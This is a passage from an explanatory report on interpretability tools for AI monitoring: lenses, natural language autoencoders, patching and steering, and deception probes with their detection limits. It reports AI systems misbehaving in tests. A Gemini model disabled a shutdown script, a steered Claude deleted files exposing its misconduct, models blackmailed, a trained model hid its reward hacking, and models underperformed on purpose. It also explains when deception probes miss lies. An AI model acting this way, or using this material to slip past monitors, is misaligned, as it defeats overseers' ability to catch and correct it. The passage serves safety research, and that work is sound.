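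The words that do appear can also mislead. A concept appeared in the readout more often when the model was told to ignore it than when it wasn't mentioned, and mentioning it sometimes had almost as much effect as asking the model to focus on it. If the bug report contains "please don't just skip the tests", the lens may well show "skip". The readout also doesn't show how the words relate, so "skip" and "tests" could appear whether the model plans to skip the tests or has decided not to. Concepts without a single-token name may not show up clearly.

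The words a model can report account for only a small part of its activation. Gurnee and colleagues split the model's representations of various concepts into two parts. The first, which a few lens directions could express, held about 6–7% of the variance, and the remainder held about 93%. They then swapped one concept for another, such as rugby for soccer, when the model was about to name what it was thinking of. Swapping the small part put the new concept among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the large part, rescaled to the same size, did so in only 5%. A tool with a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.9 could therefore, in principle, miss nearly everything the model was able to report.

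Outside tests of the lens give mixed results. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, written at Anthropic's request, Neel Nanda reports reproducing several of the paper's findings on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B with only 25 prompts. Nanda's group also found Chinese tokens meaning "what does it mean" on ambiguous sentences. An English vocabulary has no single token for this, so what a lens can find depends partly on how the developer divided text into tokens. Nanda judges the lens clearly useful for generating hypotheses but less useful for confirming them.

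A reader's comment on the review supports that judgement. The commenter tested whether a lens could detect when a Qwen model silently followed hints. The lens scored 0.746 and a method based on word counts scored 0.690, a difference too small to meet the margin the commenter had set in advance.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports that the logit lens beat the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. This is weak evidence about current models, because both GPT-2 models are small and old, and the test measured how well each lens predicted upcoming tokens rather than unspoken steps. Scores for such tools can also mislead. One altered version of the J-lens appeared to win at seven layers only because it kept returning commas and other common tokens.

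### What the J++ lens changed

The J-lens gives every position in the training text equal weight, and some positions contribute mostly noise. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version, the J++ lens, in October 2026. It sorts each layer's activations into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines them with learned weights:

$$J_\ell^{++} = \sum_c w_c\, J_{\ell,c}$$

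In practice, the weights mostly discard clusters that give poor readouts. J++ also adopts a change from another version, the R-lens. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the R-lens changes only how software computes the rates of change, leaving the model's forward pass identical to the last bit, and this change gives cleaner readings at early layers. Finally, J++ filters out spurious tokens.

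J++ is still one matrix per layer, so it can replace the old lens. Ayonrinde and Lindsey found that it recovers the unspoken steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, though they present the work as preliminary. It is also further from a plain average of measured effects, because its makers tuned it to give good readouts. The J-lens and J++ can produce different words from the same activation, so recording only "Jacobian lens" does not identify which one was used.

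### Describing an activation in sentences

Anthropic published natural language autoencoders in May 2026. Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses an activation and rebuilds it, but what passes between the two halves is ordinary text. Both halves start as copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives one activation in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens.
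2. The reconstructor receives only the description and produces a list of numbers.
3. Training compares this list with the original activation. It rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a close match, and adjusts the reconstructor to make the match closer.

With h for the activation and z for the description, training minimises the average of

$$\|h - \text{reconstructor}(z)\|^2$$

Copies of the model cannot do this at first, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues begin with a warm-up. They show Claude Opus 4.5 pieces of text, ask it what a language model must be "thinking about" at the end of each one, and train both halves on the answers. This gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, which the main training raises to between 0.6 and 0.8. The error is then still typically 45% to 63% as large as the activation's distance from the average.

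### Why a good reconstruction can come from a false description

Suppose the verbalizer writes "a recipe for soup" whenever the activation represents a shortcut, and the reconstructor has learned to turn "a recipe for soup" back into that activation. The reconstruction would be excellent even though the description is false, because the training formula scores only whether the reconstructor can decode the verbalizer's text, not whether the text is true.

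Something like this happened in early experiments, where some runs without the warm-up drifted into garbled text while the FVE kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes in the finished systems by paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points and translating them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor does not depend on exact wording or word order. But the soup code would also pass these tests, because the altered descriptions would still mention soup.

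A more realistic problem is a description that is only roughly right. For a text about Korean royal records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. A false claim like this can help the reconstructor because it points to the right general topic. When the researchers deleted claims one at a time, deleting true claims hurt reconstruction most on average, followed by false claims related to the text, then unrelated false claims. The pattern was too noisy to show whether any particular claim was true.

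The words may also come from the verbalizer rather than the activation. The verbalizer is a full language model that can make its own inferences, and its warm-up trained it on another model's guesses about what a model would be thinking. Nobody can yet trace a sentence in a description to a particular part of the activation.

### Tests with partly known answers

Since nobody knows everything an activation contains, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five kinds of test in which they could anticipate some of its content, such as a user's occupation when the context makes it clear. Descriptions became more informative over training for all three models tested, Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Some gains were small. On one classification test, the score for Opus 4.6 rose from 83% to 86%. A language model that only read the input would probably do well on all five kinds of test, so the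 results show that training improves the descriptions but don't establish that the tool finds anything the text would not reveal.

A further check used Haiku 4.5 to judge whether the descriptions' claims about the input text were true. False claims were common, and their rate stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about a text's theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were right more often than isolated ones. These findings apply only to claims that can be checked against the text. The error rate is unknown for claims about the model's internal activity, which are the ones an investigator wants.

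The researchers indirectly checked one such claim, that the model suspects it is being tested. They took 50 random tokens from each response, generated a description for each token, and marked the response as aware if a grader found suspicion of a test in any of the 50 descriptions. They then compared conditions that should make suspicion more or less likely. The share of responses marked as aware was generally higher on tests than in real use. It rose when they steered the model's activations towards awareness of testing and fell when they steered away from it. More realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged.

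The measure exceeded 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in writing. Noqta (2026) reports about 26% for a coding benchmark and under 1% for real conversations on Claude.ai.

These percentages are useful for comparisons but do not show how strongly the model believed anything. A response counts as aware if any one of 50 tokens qualifies, so the result is very sensitive to small error rates. If each description had an independent 1% chance of a false flag, about 40% of responses would count as aware. The measure can also miss clear cases. In a blackmail scenario, it detected less awareness than the model had stated outright, probably because 50 tokens are a small sample of a long response.

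In a comparison set of 50 internal coding sessions, the method flagged two, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. The descriptions had reflected the topic, and the same error occurs with probes.

### What the descriptions found in Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used the tool while auditing Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it switched to Russian, and the tool's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply began, even before the user mentioned vodka. Replacing "vodka" with "champagne" did not stop the switch. Across five conversations, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model would switch to and rarely mentioned any other foreign language.

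This suggested that the training data might contain prompts that had been translated into English while their answers stayed in the original language. The researchers looked for such examples and found them. This is the most convincing check in the paper, because the data exists independently of any tool for reading activations.

In another case, the researchers rigged a calculator tool to return 492 for a sum whose answer was 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and relied on that answer. Deception also appeared in the descriptions, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the mismatch rather than planned to deceive.

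They checked the case with an attribution graph, which estimates how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for "ends in 91" had a larger estimated contribution than one for "ends in 92". This supports the account of where the answer came from but does not settle whether "deception" was the right word. The check is also less independent than the training data because it relies on another set of labels. Nanda similarly expects the results of lenses and natural language autoencoders to be correlated because both draw on the structure of the model's embeddings, so agreement between them is only moderate support.

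### An auditing test

The model with the hidden motive was a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained on invented documents. The documents described an Oxford study of 52 flaws shared by all reward models, the systems that score answers during training. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of the flaws and conceal that it was doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 investigate the model with different sets of tools. They counted a run as a success if Sonnet's report established that the model had learned about these flaws as a documented phenomenon.

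With a natural language autoencoder, the investigator sometimes succeeded without access to the training data. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. Noqta reports success rates of 12–15% with natural language autoencoders and under 3% for the baselines. The tool succeeded at several times the baseline rate, but roughly seven runs in eight still failed. An investigator that could search only the early training data found the invented documents almost immediately, and the descriptions added nothing.

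The researchers changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model, which earlier rules had undervalued, so the scores depend partly on that judgement. The verbalizer began as a copy of the trained model, so its weights already held knowledge of the fake study. When its description of a chocolate recipe mentioned "known reward model biases", that idea may have been in the activation, or the verbalizer may have supplied it. The clue could help an auditor in either case, but it would support a claim about what the model represented while writing the recipe only if the idea was in the activation.

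The results also depended on the layer. Natural language autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up the network produced text that named individual biases but not the reward model behind them. The text from one trained just below the middle did name the reward model.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about an activation. Its training data pairs activations with questions whose answers are already known, for example because an earlier instruction in the conversation determined them. An investigator can ask the oracle directly about a shortcut instead of relying on a description to mention one. The company could also ask it the same question about many labelled cases and measure its error rate, as it would for a probe.

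An oracle asked whether a model is planning a shortcut can produce a plausible yes from the question alone. A natural language autoencoder that mentions a shortcut without that cue gives somewhat stronger evidence. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles on a single narrow set of questions and found that simple rewording moved their scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, one oracle confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. Better-trained oracles may be more reliable.

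These tools also differ in how much computation they need. A lens needs one matrix multiplication per layer, while a natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens for each activation. Describing every token of a thousand-token response at one layer would take about half a million tokens, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

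### Two teams change direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had stopped aiming for a complete account of how networks work. Nanda and colleagues were disappointed with their own and others' progress towards that goal, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools. They now start from a specific safety problem, test progress on a measurable task, and try the simplest methods first.

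Their main example comes from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests, largely because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a direction for that recognition from the model's activations, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better. In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. Its chain of thought suggested it was confused about which instruction took priority, and once the prompt made this clear, it always complied.

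Critics object that judging all research by quick results discourages the open-ended work that leads to breakthroughs. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true and want some of the field to continue such work, but think too many researchers already prefer it. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that natural language autoencoders fail by both standards, since nobody can trace their descriptions to parts of an activation, and the descriptions can include thoughts the model didn't have. Both faults are real, but finding the faulty training data behind the language switching was a practical success, and the descriptions led the researchers to it.

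*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic, where the interpretability team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within six to 18 months. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, and Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models. Another is that Anthropic needs to explain incidents in which its models did things they should not have.

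Lindsey argues that the decline of written reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. The J-lens is one candidate, and Gurnee and colleagues think it needs little enough compute to flag transcripts for review at scale. They do not claim that it would be sufficient for monitoring, because a harmful behaviour that training had made automatic might never appear in the readout.

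## When does a reading show what caused the behaviour?

Suppose further tests convince the company that the 0.91 reading shows the model did represent a shortcut at layer 20. That representation may still only reflect an idea in the bug report, and the patch may have gone wrong for another reason, such as the model misreading the code.

### Present and used

A probe finds information in the activations whether or not later layers use it. Suppose a model has only two numbers at layer 20, and both are 1 when it represents a shortcut and 0 otherwise. If later layers use only the first, a probe on the second is still right every time, but changing the second doesn't affect the output. In a real residual stream, many probes with different weights can be equally accurate, so a probe's accuracy doesn't show which direction the model uses, if any.

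*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) describes linear probes that separate test prompts from real-world prompts in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The probes also classify existing safety tests as tests. This is evidence that the model's activations contain information that distinguishes the two kinds of prompt, but not that the model behaves differently when tested. In its assessment of a later model, Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that internal representations appear largely able to distinguish tests from real use, but that this has had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

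A monitor can be useful even if it reads something the model does not use, as long as what it reads stays correlated with the behaviour, but that correlation may not last when the inputs change. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used internal features to predict whether a model's answers would be correct. On unfamiliar kinds of input, features with a causal role in the behaviour gave better predictions than features chosen without regard to cause.

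Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort such questions using the "causal ladder" of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. The lowest rung, association, covers whether high shortcut scores go with bad patches. The next, intervention, covers whether changing the activation changes the patches on average. The customer's question belongs on the top rung, the counterfactual, because it asks whether this particular patch would have been different if the activation had been.

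### Changing an activation during a run

To show what caused the behaviour, and not only what was associated with it, the company has to replay the run, change part of the model's internal computation, and let the model continue from there. It can do this in three main ways.

| Method | What the company might change | What it would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Remove the shortcut direction from the layer-20 list, or replace a component's output with zero or its average | Whether the patch changes without it |
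| Patching | Copy the layer-20 list, or part of it, from a run on another bug report | Whether the copied part carries a difference that affects the output |
| Steering | Add or subtract a multiple of the shortcut direction, often at every token | Whether pushing the model that way changes what it writes |

If h is the list and d is a direction of length 1, the arithmetic for ablating or steering along d is

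$$h_{\text{ablated}} = h - (d \cdot h)\,d, \qquad h_{\text{steered}} = h + \alpha d$$

The number α sets the strength and sign of the steering.

### A recovery score of 0.5

Patching needs two runs. The clean run shows the behaviour under study, and the corrupted run, on an altered input, does not. Suppose the customer's bug report leads the model to begin its patch with "skip", while a version with one sentence changed leads it to begin with "fix". The company measures each run by the model's score for "skip" minus its score for "fix", before softmax. It then runs the changed report again, but copies in the last token's layer-20 list from the original run. The usual summary is

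$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

If the clean run scores 4.0, the corrupted run −1.0 and the patched run 1.5, recovery is

$$\frac{1.5 - (-1.0)}{4.0 - (-1.0)} = \frac{2.5}{5.0} = 0.5$$

Copying the list moved the score halfway from "fix" to "skip". Because the company changed nothing else, this test shows, as no probe could, that something in the list affects the choice between the two words, at least for this pair of reports.

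But 0.5 does not mean that the list is responsible for half of the behaviour. Scores from different places need not add up to 1, because two places can carry the same information. The score also doesn't isolate the effect of the shortcut, because the company copied all 8,192 numbers, including everything else that differs between the two reports. Nor does it show whether the original run needed this list. To test that, the company would copy the list in the other direction, from the changed report into the original, and see whether "skip" goes away. If 0.5 were an average over many pairs, the score could be 1 on half of them and 0 on the rest.

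A score of 1 can be even less informative when the patch replaces every token's list at one layer. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that such a patch always gives the full effect, because the later layers have no other information about how the inputs differ. In their example of a movie review with two changed words, patching either word alone at layer 2 moved the answer about half as far as patching the whole layer.

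Recovery for the same run also depends on the metric. If "skip" and "fix" are the only possible words, the scores of 4.0, −1.0 and 1.5 correspond to probabilities of 98%, 27% and 82% for "skip". Recovery is 0.5 when calculated from the scores, about 0.77 when calculated from the probabilities, and 1 if the company records only which word is more likely.

The result also depends on the choice of intervention. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, compared a small image classifier with a simplified version of it by swapping internal values between pairs of images in both models. The two models gave the same answer 99% of the time when each value had a 10% chance of being swapped, but 69% of the time when the chance was 50%.

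### Unnatural states, dormant pathways and backups

An intervention can put the model in a state that no input would produce. If a number inside the model normally stays between 8 and 12, setting it to zero may disrupt everything that depends on it. The output then changes because the model handles the unusual state badly, so the change does not show what the number does in ordinary runs.

A stranger problem is that an intervention can switch on a pathway the model never uses. Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion and demonstrate it with a tiny network. In a version with three internal numbers, the first and third copy the input and the second is always zero. The output is twice the second number plus the third, so nothing reads the first. An input of 1 gives the state (1, 0, 1) and an output of 1, while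 an input of 5 gives (5, 0, 5) and an output of 5. Here is what happens when someone copies parts of the second run into the first:

| Part copied | New state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | (5, 0, 5) | 5 |
| Third number | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First number | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second number | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| The direction "first plus second" | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| The direction "first minus second" | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

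Copying a direction transfers only the part of the difference between the runs that lies along it. The first number differs by 4 between the runs and the second is the same in both, so copying the direction "first plus second" adds 2 to each. This makes the second number nonzero, which never happens in an ordinary run, and the output rises to 5. A researcher who tried only this direction would get a perfect recovery score and wrongly conclude that the network stores its answer in that direction, when it actually uses the third number.

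Makelov and colleagues suggest two checks. One is to remove the part of the direction that the rest of the model does not use, then patch again. In this example, that leaves only the second number, and the effect disappears. The other is to compare how much each part of the direction varies across ordinary examples, and here the second number does not vary at all.

Tanyel and Ayvaz add a third check, comparing the effect of patching a direction with the effect of copying the whole state. They studied distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction so that patching it produces a desired answer. For movie reviews in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching the learned direction moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole state did. Across six small models, the ratio ranged from 2.0 to 4.8.

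Part of a state can have more effect than the whole state only if the rest has the opposite effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that the effects of perpendicular parts of a state add up, at least approximately, to the effect of the whole. In the tiny network this is exact. Copying the third number adds 4 to the output, copying "first plus second" adds 4, and copying "first minus second" subtracts 4, for a total of 4. Most of the excess went away when the researchers trained the directions to match the effect of the whole state instead of rewarding ever larger effects, so it had come largely from the training. They note that other researchers dispute whether dormant pathways explain the illusion in real models, but the comparison with the whole state is useful either way.

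Backup mechanisms cause the opposite mistake. Suppose two components each push the output towards "skip", and a later layer uses whichever signal is stronger. Ablating one has no effect because the other takes over, so a researcher who tests them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither affects the behaviour. Nanda and colleagues call this self-repair and list it among the reasons researchers cannot get clean information from causal interventions.

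### Steering Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from suspicion

Anthropic's 2025 *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* gives the full results of the steering experiment that Nanda and colleagues used as their main example. During training, the model had become more likely to say it was being tested, and models that say this rarely misbehave. Anthropic wanted to know whether the model might also suspect a test without saying so, and behave better as a result.

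The researchers used a sparse autoencoder to compare an early version of the model with the final one. Several of the features whose activity grew most on tests of misbehaviour had labels such as "fake or suspicious content". The researchers then chose 14 directions that might represent awareness of being tested. Ten were features, and the other four came from pairs of prompts, for example by subtracting the activations for "The following is a real scenario" from those for "The following is a fictional scenario".

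They then subtracted each direction at every token while the model worked through 100 invented scenarios designed to elicit misbehaviour, including one in which it could delete files that would expose its own misconduct.

| Condition | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, no steering | 0 of 100 |
| Sonnet 4.5, awareness directions subtracted | 0% to 5% for most directions, 8–9% at most |
| Sonnet 4.5, ten random features as controls | 0 |
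| Claude Sonnet 4, no steering | About 11% |

Without steering, the model mentioned a test in more than 80% of the scenarios. Subtracting any of the 14 directions significantly reduced this rate, while the random features reduced it less.

Anthropic concludes that Sonnet 4.5's good behaviour depends partly on awareness of being tested. It found no evidence that the model was trying to fool its evaluators, and suggests that recognising a test may simply remind the model of its ethical principles. Nanda and colleagues go further, writing that the tests were measuring evaluation awareness instead of alignment. Anthropic's other results do not support this stronger claim. In financial-crime scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved, with or without steering. On 50 research-sabotage prompts, steering raised its rate of misbehaviour from zero to a few percent, while Sonnet 4 misbehaved more than 40%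 of the time without steering.

The 8–9% could have other explanations. The directions might represent good behaviour as well as tests, in which case subtracting them would directly make the model behave worse. Anthropic cannot rule this out but thinks it unlikely, because neither the prompt pairs nor the features refer to ethics. Nanda and colleagues also raise this possibility and doubt that it applies here. Anthropic also acknowledges that the steering may have degraded the model's reasoning. In the scenario with the incriminating files, the steered model deleted them without discussing the decision, which is unusual when it misbehaves without steering.

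The random features are meant to address this second explanation, but they only partly do. Anthropic scaled them to the same size as the ten chosen features but did not scale the four prompt-pair directions to that size. Nanda and colleagues report that the best direction came from a prompt pair, so the controls do not show what a random push as large as that direction would have done. The highest rate is also the best of 14 attempts, at strengths the researchers tuned by hand to make effects visible, so it probably overstates what a typical direction does.

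A replication by AISI's Model Transparency Team suggests that the choice of controls matters even more. According to Smith's *UK AISI Team Finds Control Steering Vectors Skew GLM-5 Alignment Tests*, an AI-generated news summary, the team applied Anthropic's approach to the open model GLM-5 in a scenario that can elicit blackmail. A control direction derived from two sentences about placing a book on the top or bottom shelf changed the blackmail rate about as much as a direction for evaluation awareness did. Steering towards the bottom shelf typically led to blackmail, while steering towards the top shelf led to none, and the model often mentioned being in a test. The team still thinks that Anthropic's experiments probably detect a real effect.

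The result suggests that ten controls are too few, since an unrelated direction can have a large effect by chance. It does not refute the findings for Sonnet 4.5, because GLM-5 is a different model and the AISI controls were sentence pairs instead of random features.

Better evidence that steering can work comes from a model whose behaviour in deployment was already known. In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to write type hints, which are annotations in Python code, more often in tests than in deployment. Steering made it behave in tests as it did in deployment, even though the steering direction came from the model before this training. However, writing type hints is a much simpler behaviour than refraining from blackmail. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*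 (2025), steering open models' awareness of tests significantly changed their safety behaviour, but the effect differed between models.

Even if subtracting a direction causes misbehaviour, ordinary variation along that direction might explain little of the misbehaviour in unsteered responses. Anthropic checked this on an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5, using 1,000 unsteered responses. Among responses that did not mention a test, the features were only slightly better than chance at predicting which ones were misaligned.

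The company could run a similar experiment on the customer's bug report by subtracting the probe's shortcut direction at layer 20 and checking whether the model now repairs the bug. A single changed patch would be weak evidence, because almost any disturbance can alter an early token and so change the text that follows. The company would need to generate perhaps a hundred patches with the direction subtracted and a hundred without, then repeat the test with dozens of unrelated directions of the same size. If subtracting the shortcut direction made real repairs much more common and subtracting the others did not, and the model still handled other bugs normally, this would be good evidence that the representation affected the model's behaviour.

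### How often researchers claim too much

Joshi and colleagues measured how well the wording of research papers matches their methods. They took 186 claims from 50 papers on the insides of models, and placed both the method and the wording of each claim on Pearl's ladder:

| Rung | Methods | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Probes, feature activity | "predicts", "is decodable from" |
| Intervention | Patching, ablation, steering | "causally affects", "is sufficient for" |
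| Counterfactual | Tests of necessity or uniqueness | "encodes", "represents", "the circuit" |

The wording was on a higher rung than the method for 53.5% of the claims. In most of these cases the gap was one rung, as when a patching experiment finds a set of components that affects a behaviour and the paper calls it "the circuit". The gap was two rungs for 12.4% of all claims, as when a paper describes a probe's success as "the model encodes X". Papers on circuits had the highest average rate of mismatch (64%) and papers on practical applications the lowest (35%). The researchers cited the paper on Google DeepMind's Gemini probes as an example of wording that matches its evidence.

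The exact figure depends heavily on which coder is used. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main coding with some human oversight, and seven language models, including Opus 4.5, then coded the same claims from a fixed prompt. Their rates ranged from 34% to 66%, and Opus 4.5's rate was 42% this time. Agreement on the wording was below the level the researchers had set in advance. People checked 43 of the claims against the papers and corrected 16% of them, mostly for errors about where in the paper the claim appeared.

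The figures also depend heavily on how one understands a few common verbs. Many researchers use "encodes" to mean only that a probe can find something. The codebook puts the word on the top rung, but Joshi and colleagues' checklist for authors lists "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The coding also ignored hedges such as "may". Excluding claims that went beyond their evidence only because of conventional phrasing lowers the rate to 47%. The figures measure how easily a reader could take away more than an experiment showed, and Joshi and colleagues warn against citing them as evidence that the findings themselves are unreliable.

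Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, looked instead for what papers leave unstated. An identification assumption is a condition that must hold before a measured effect supports a causal claim. For patching, they list three:

- The chosen components account for all the pathways behind the behaviour.
- The patch does not activate dormant pathways.
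- The metric reflects the property of interest.

In a review of ten well-known papers, none had a section devoted to the assumptions behind its causal claims. Six discussed these assumptions in part, and four did not state them. None tested whether an assumption was false, although three included a partial check. Five treated a good score, such as a large ablation effect, as support for a causal claim without separating the score from the assumptions behind the claim, and three more did so in part. The two papers that clearly separated the score from the assumptions were both about how such methods fail.

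Lin and Liu picked the ten papers by hand and one person coded them all, so the counts do not estimate how common the problem is. They also had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section in any of them. But the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, so they could not tell whether the full papers had such a section. The coders also agreed poorly on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions (a kappa of 0.26, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Depending on how one settles their disagreements, 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a score in place of assumptions.

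The finding about the ten full papers is more informative, although the lack of an assumptions section is partly a matter of custom. Economists often include one, while researchers who study neural networks have no such tradition, and a paper can state its assumptions elsewhere. But the four papers that stated none leave readers to work out what could make the claim false.

### Certifying an average

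Asiaee's proposal, from July 2026, deals with a statistical weakness. Researchers usually report one average from a limited number of interventions, and often watch the result as it comes in. If the company checked its average recovery after every hundred runs and stopped as soon as it looked good, an ordinary 95% confidence interval would be wrong more than 5% of the time. Certified interventional fidelity allows this kind of checking:

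1. The evaluator declares which inputs and interventions the claim covers, how to sample them, and a score between 0 and 1, such as recovery.
2. The evaluator runs random samples and keeps an average.
3. After each run, the evaluator computes a margin of error that holds however often anyone looks and whenever they stop.
4. Once the average minus the margin is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.90, the evaluator can certify that the true average is too.

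The simplest margin after n runs is

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}$$

Here δ is the acceptable chance of error, such as 5%. The values of δₙ for all possible n add up to δ, so the chance that the true average is ever outside the margin is at most 5%. After 2,000 runs, the margin is 0.070. Someone who fixed the number of runs in advance and looked only once could use a margin of 0.030. Asiaee also gives a more complex version whose margin narrows when the scores vary little. In tests on the small model GPT-2, this version reduced the margin to about 0.005.

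Those tests used sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Restoring 13 of the model's 144 attention heads in a corrupted run gave an average recovery of 0.972. With the narrower margin, Asiaee could certify an average of at least 0.90 after 102 samples and at least 0.95 after 357. But restoring only three heads gave 0.964, and Asiaee could also certify at least 0.95 for that set, after 840 samples. Because both certificates are valid, neither shows that its set of heads is the mechanism.

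Asiaee records any recovery above 1 as 1 and any recovery below 0 as 0. In the company's example, a patched score of 9.0 would give a recovery of 2.0, which Asiaee would record as 1. This hides the overshoot that Tanyel and Ayvaz treat as a warning sign.

The certificate covers the average for the declared inputs, interventions and score. Asiaee states that it does not establish whether the score captures the causal structure of interest. In the three-number network, copying "first plus second" gives a recovery of exactly 1 for every pair of different inputs. An evaluator could therefore soon certify an average recovery of at least 0.95 for a pathway the network never uses.

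## Can a clean reading show that something is absent?

Even if the company traces the bad patch to a shortcut, the customer will want to know what else the model might do, and whether it has a hidden objective. The company could screen thousands of conversations with a probe for deception and find nothing. That result has four possible explanations:

- The model does not deceive anyone.
- It does, but its activations represent the deception in a way that the probe does not read.
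- It does, but only in conditions that the sample did not include.
- It did so in the sample, but the scores stayed below the probe's threshold.

The probe's target is absent only in the first case, but the company's records look the same in all four. To tell them apart, the company has to know the probe's sensitivity, which is the share of real instances in which it raises an alarm.

### The 2025 deception probes

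The best-known evidence that probes can detect deception comes from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, describe the recipe:

1. Take simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
2. Present each statement as the model's own reply, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
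3. Cut off the end, so that the reply stops at "The blue whale is the", before anyone could tell whether it will be true.
4. Fit a linear probe that tells from the residual stream at one layer which instruction the model received.

The probe scores a new response by averaging over its tokens. The probe's AUROC was above 0.96 on tests that included concealed insider trading and deliberate underperformance on safety evaluations. It reportedly caught at least 96% of deceptive responses at a false positive rate of 1%.

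In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) could reproduce the probe's reported performance only by copying an apparent error in the released code. The code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across ordinary replies, but the probe scores each reply by the average across its tokens. Correcting the threshold reduced the share of deceptive responses caught on a roleplaying test from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must therefore have flagged more than 1% of ordinary replies.

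The recipe also works much better on some kinds of deception than on others. On the small model Gemma 2 9B, Natarajan and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.984 when a prompt explicitly told the model to lie, but 0.518 on deliberate underperformance. On lies told under pressure about facts the model knew, the AUROC was 0.374, so the probe tended to score honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%.

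Where a probe reads also matters. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) studied Llama-3.1-70B in scenarios that gave it a reason to deceive without telling it to. Probes trained and tested on these cases had an AUROC of 0.981 when they read the response, but 0.604 when they read the last token of the prompt. The company's shortcut probe reads the last token of the bug report. A deception probe reading there might detect almost nothing, even if the model went on to deceive.

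### Detection limits

A laboratory that finds no lead in a water sample reports that the level is below its detection limit, the smallest concentration its instrument can reliably distinguish from zero. A probe's threshold similarly limits what the probe can detect. Operators set the threshold high to keep false alarms rare, so they miss deception that scores below it.

As with the high-stakes probes, a probe with a high AUROC can still miss many cases. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of tool-using agents under pressure, reports an AUROC of 0.979 for a probe that detects falsification. The probe caught 56.8% of the deceptive runs at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns. At a stricter threshold that flagged 1%, it caught 18.9%, so about four in five deceptive runs would have looked clean. The runs came from Gemini, but the probe read the activations of another model, GLM-4.7-Flash,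 as it processed the transcripts, so a probe on Gemini itself might do better.

Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, tested lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question. One probe ranked these lies well above honest answers but flagged none of them at the benchmark's threshold. With thresholds that flagged 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of six detectors caught more than 47% of the lies on any of four models.

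### Models trained to keep a secret

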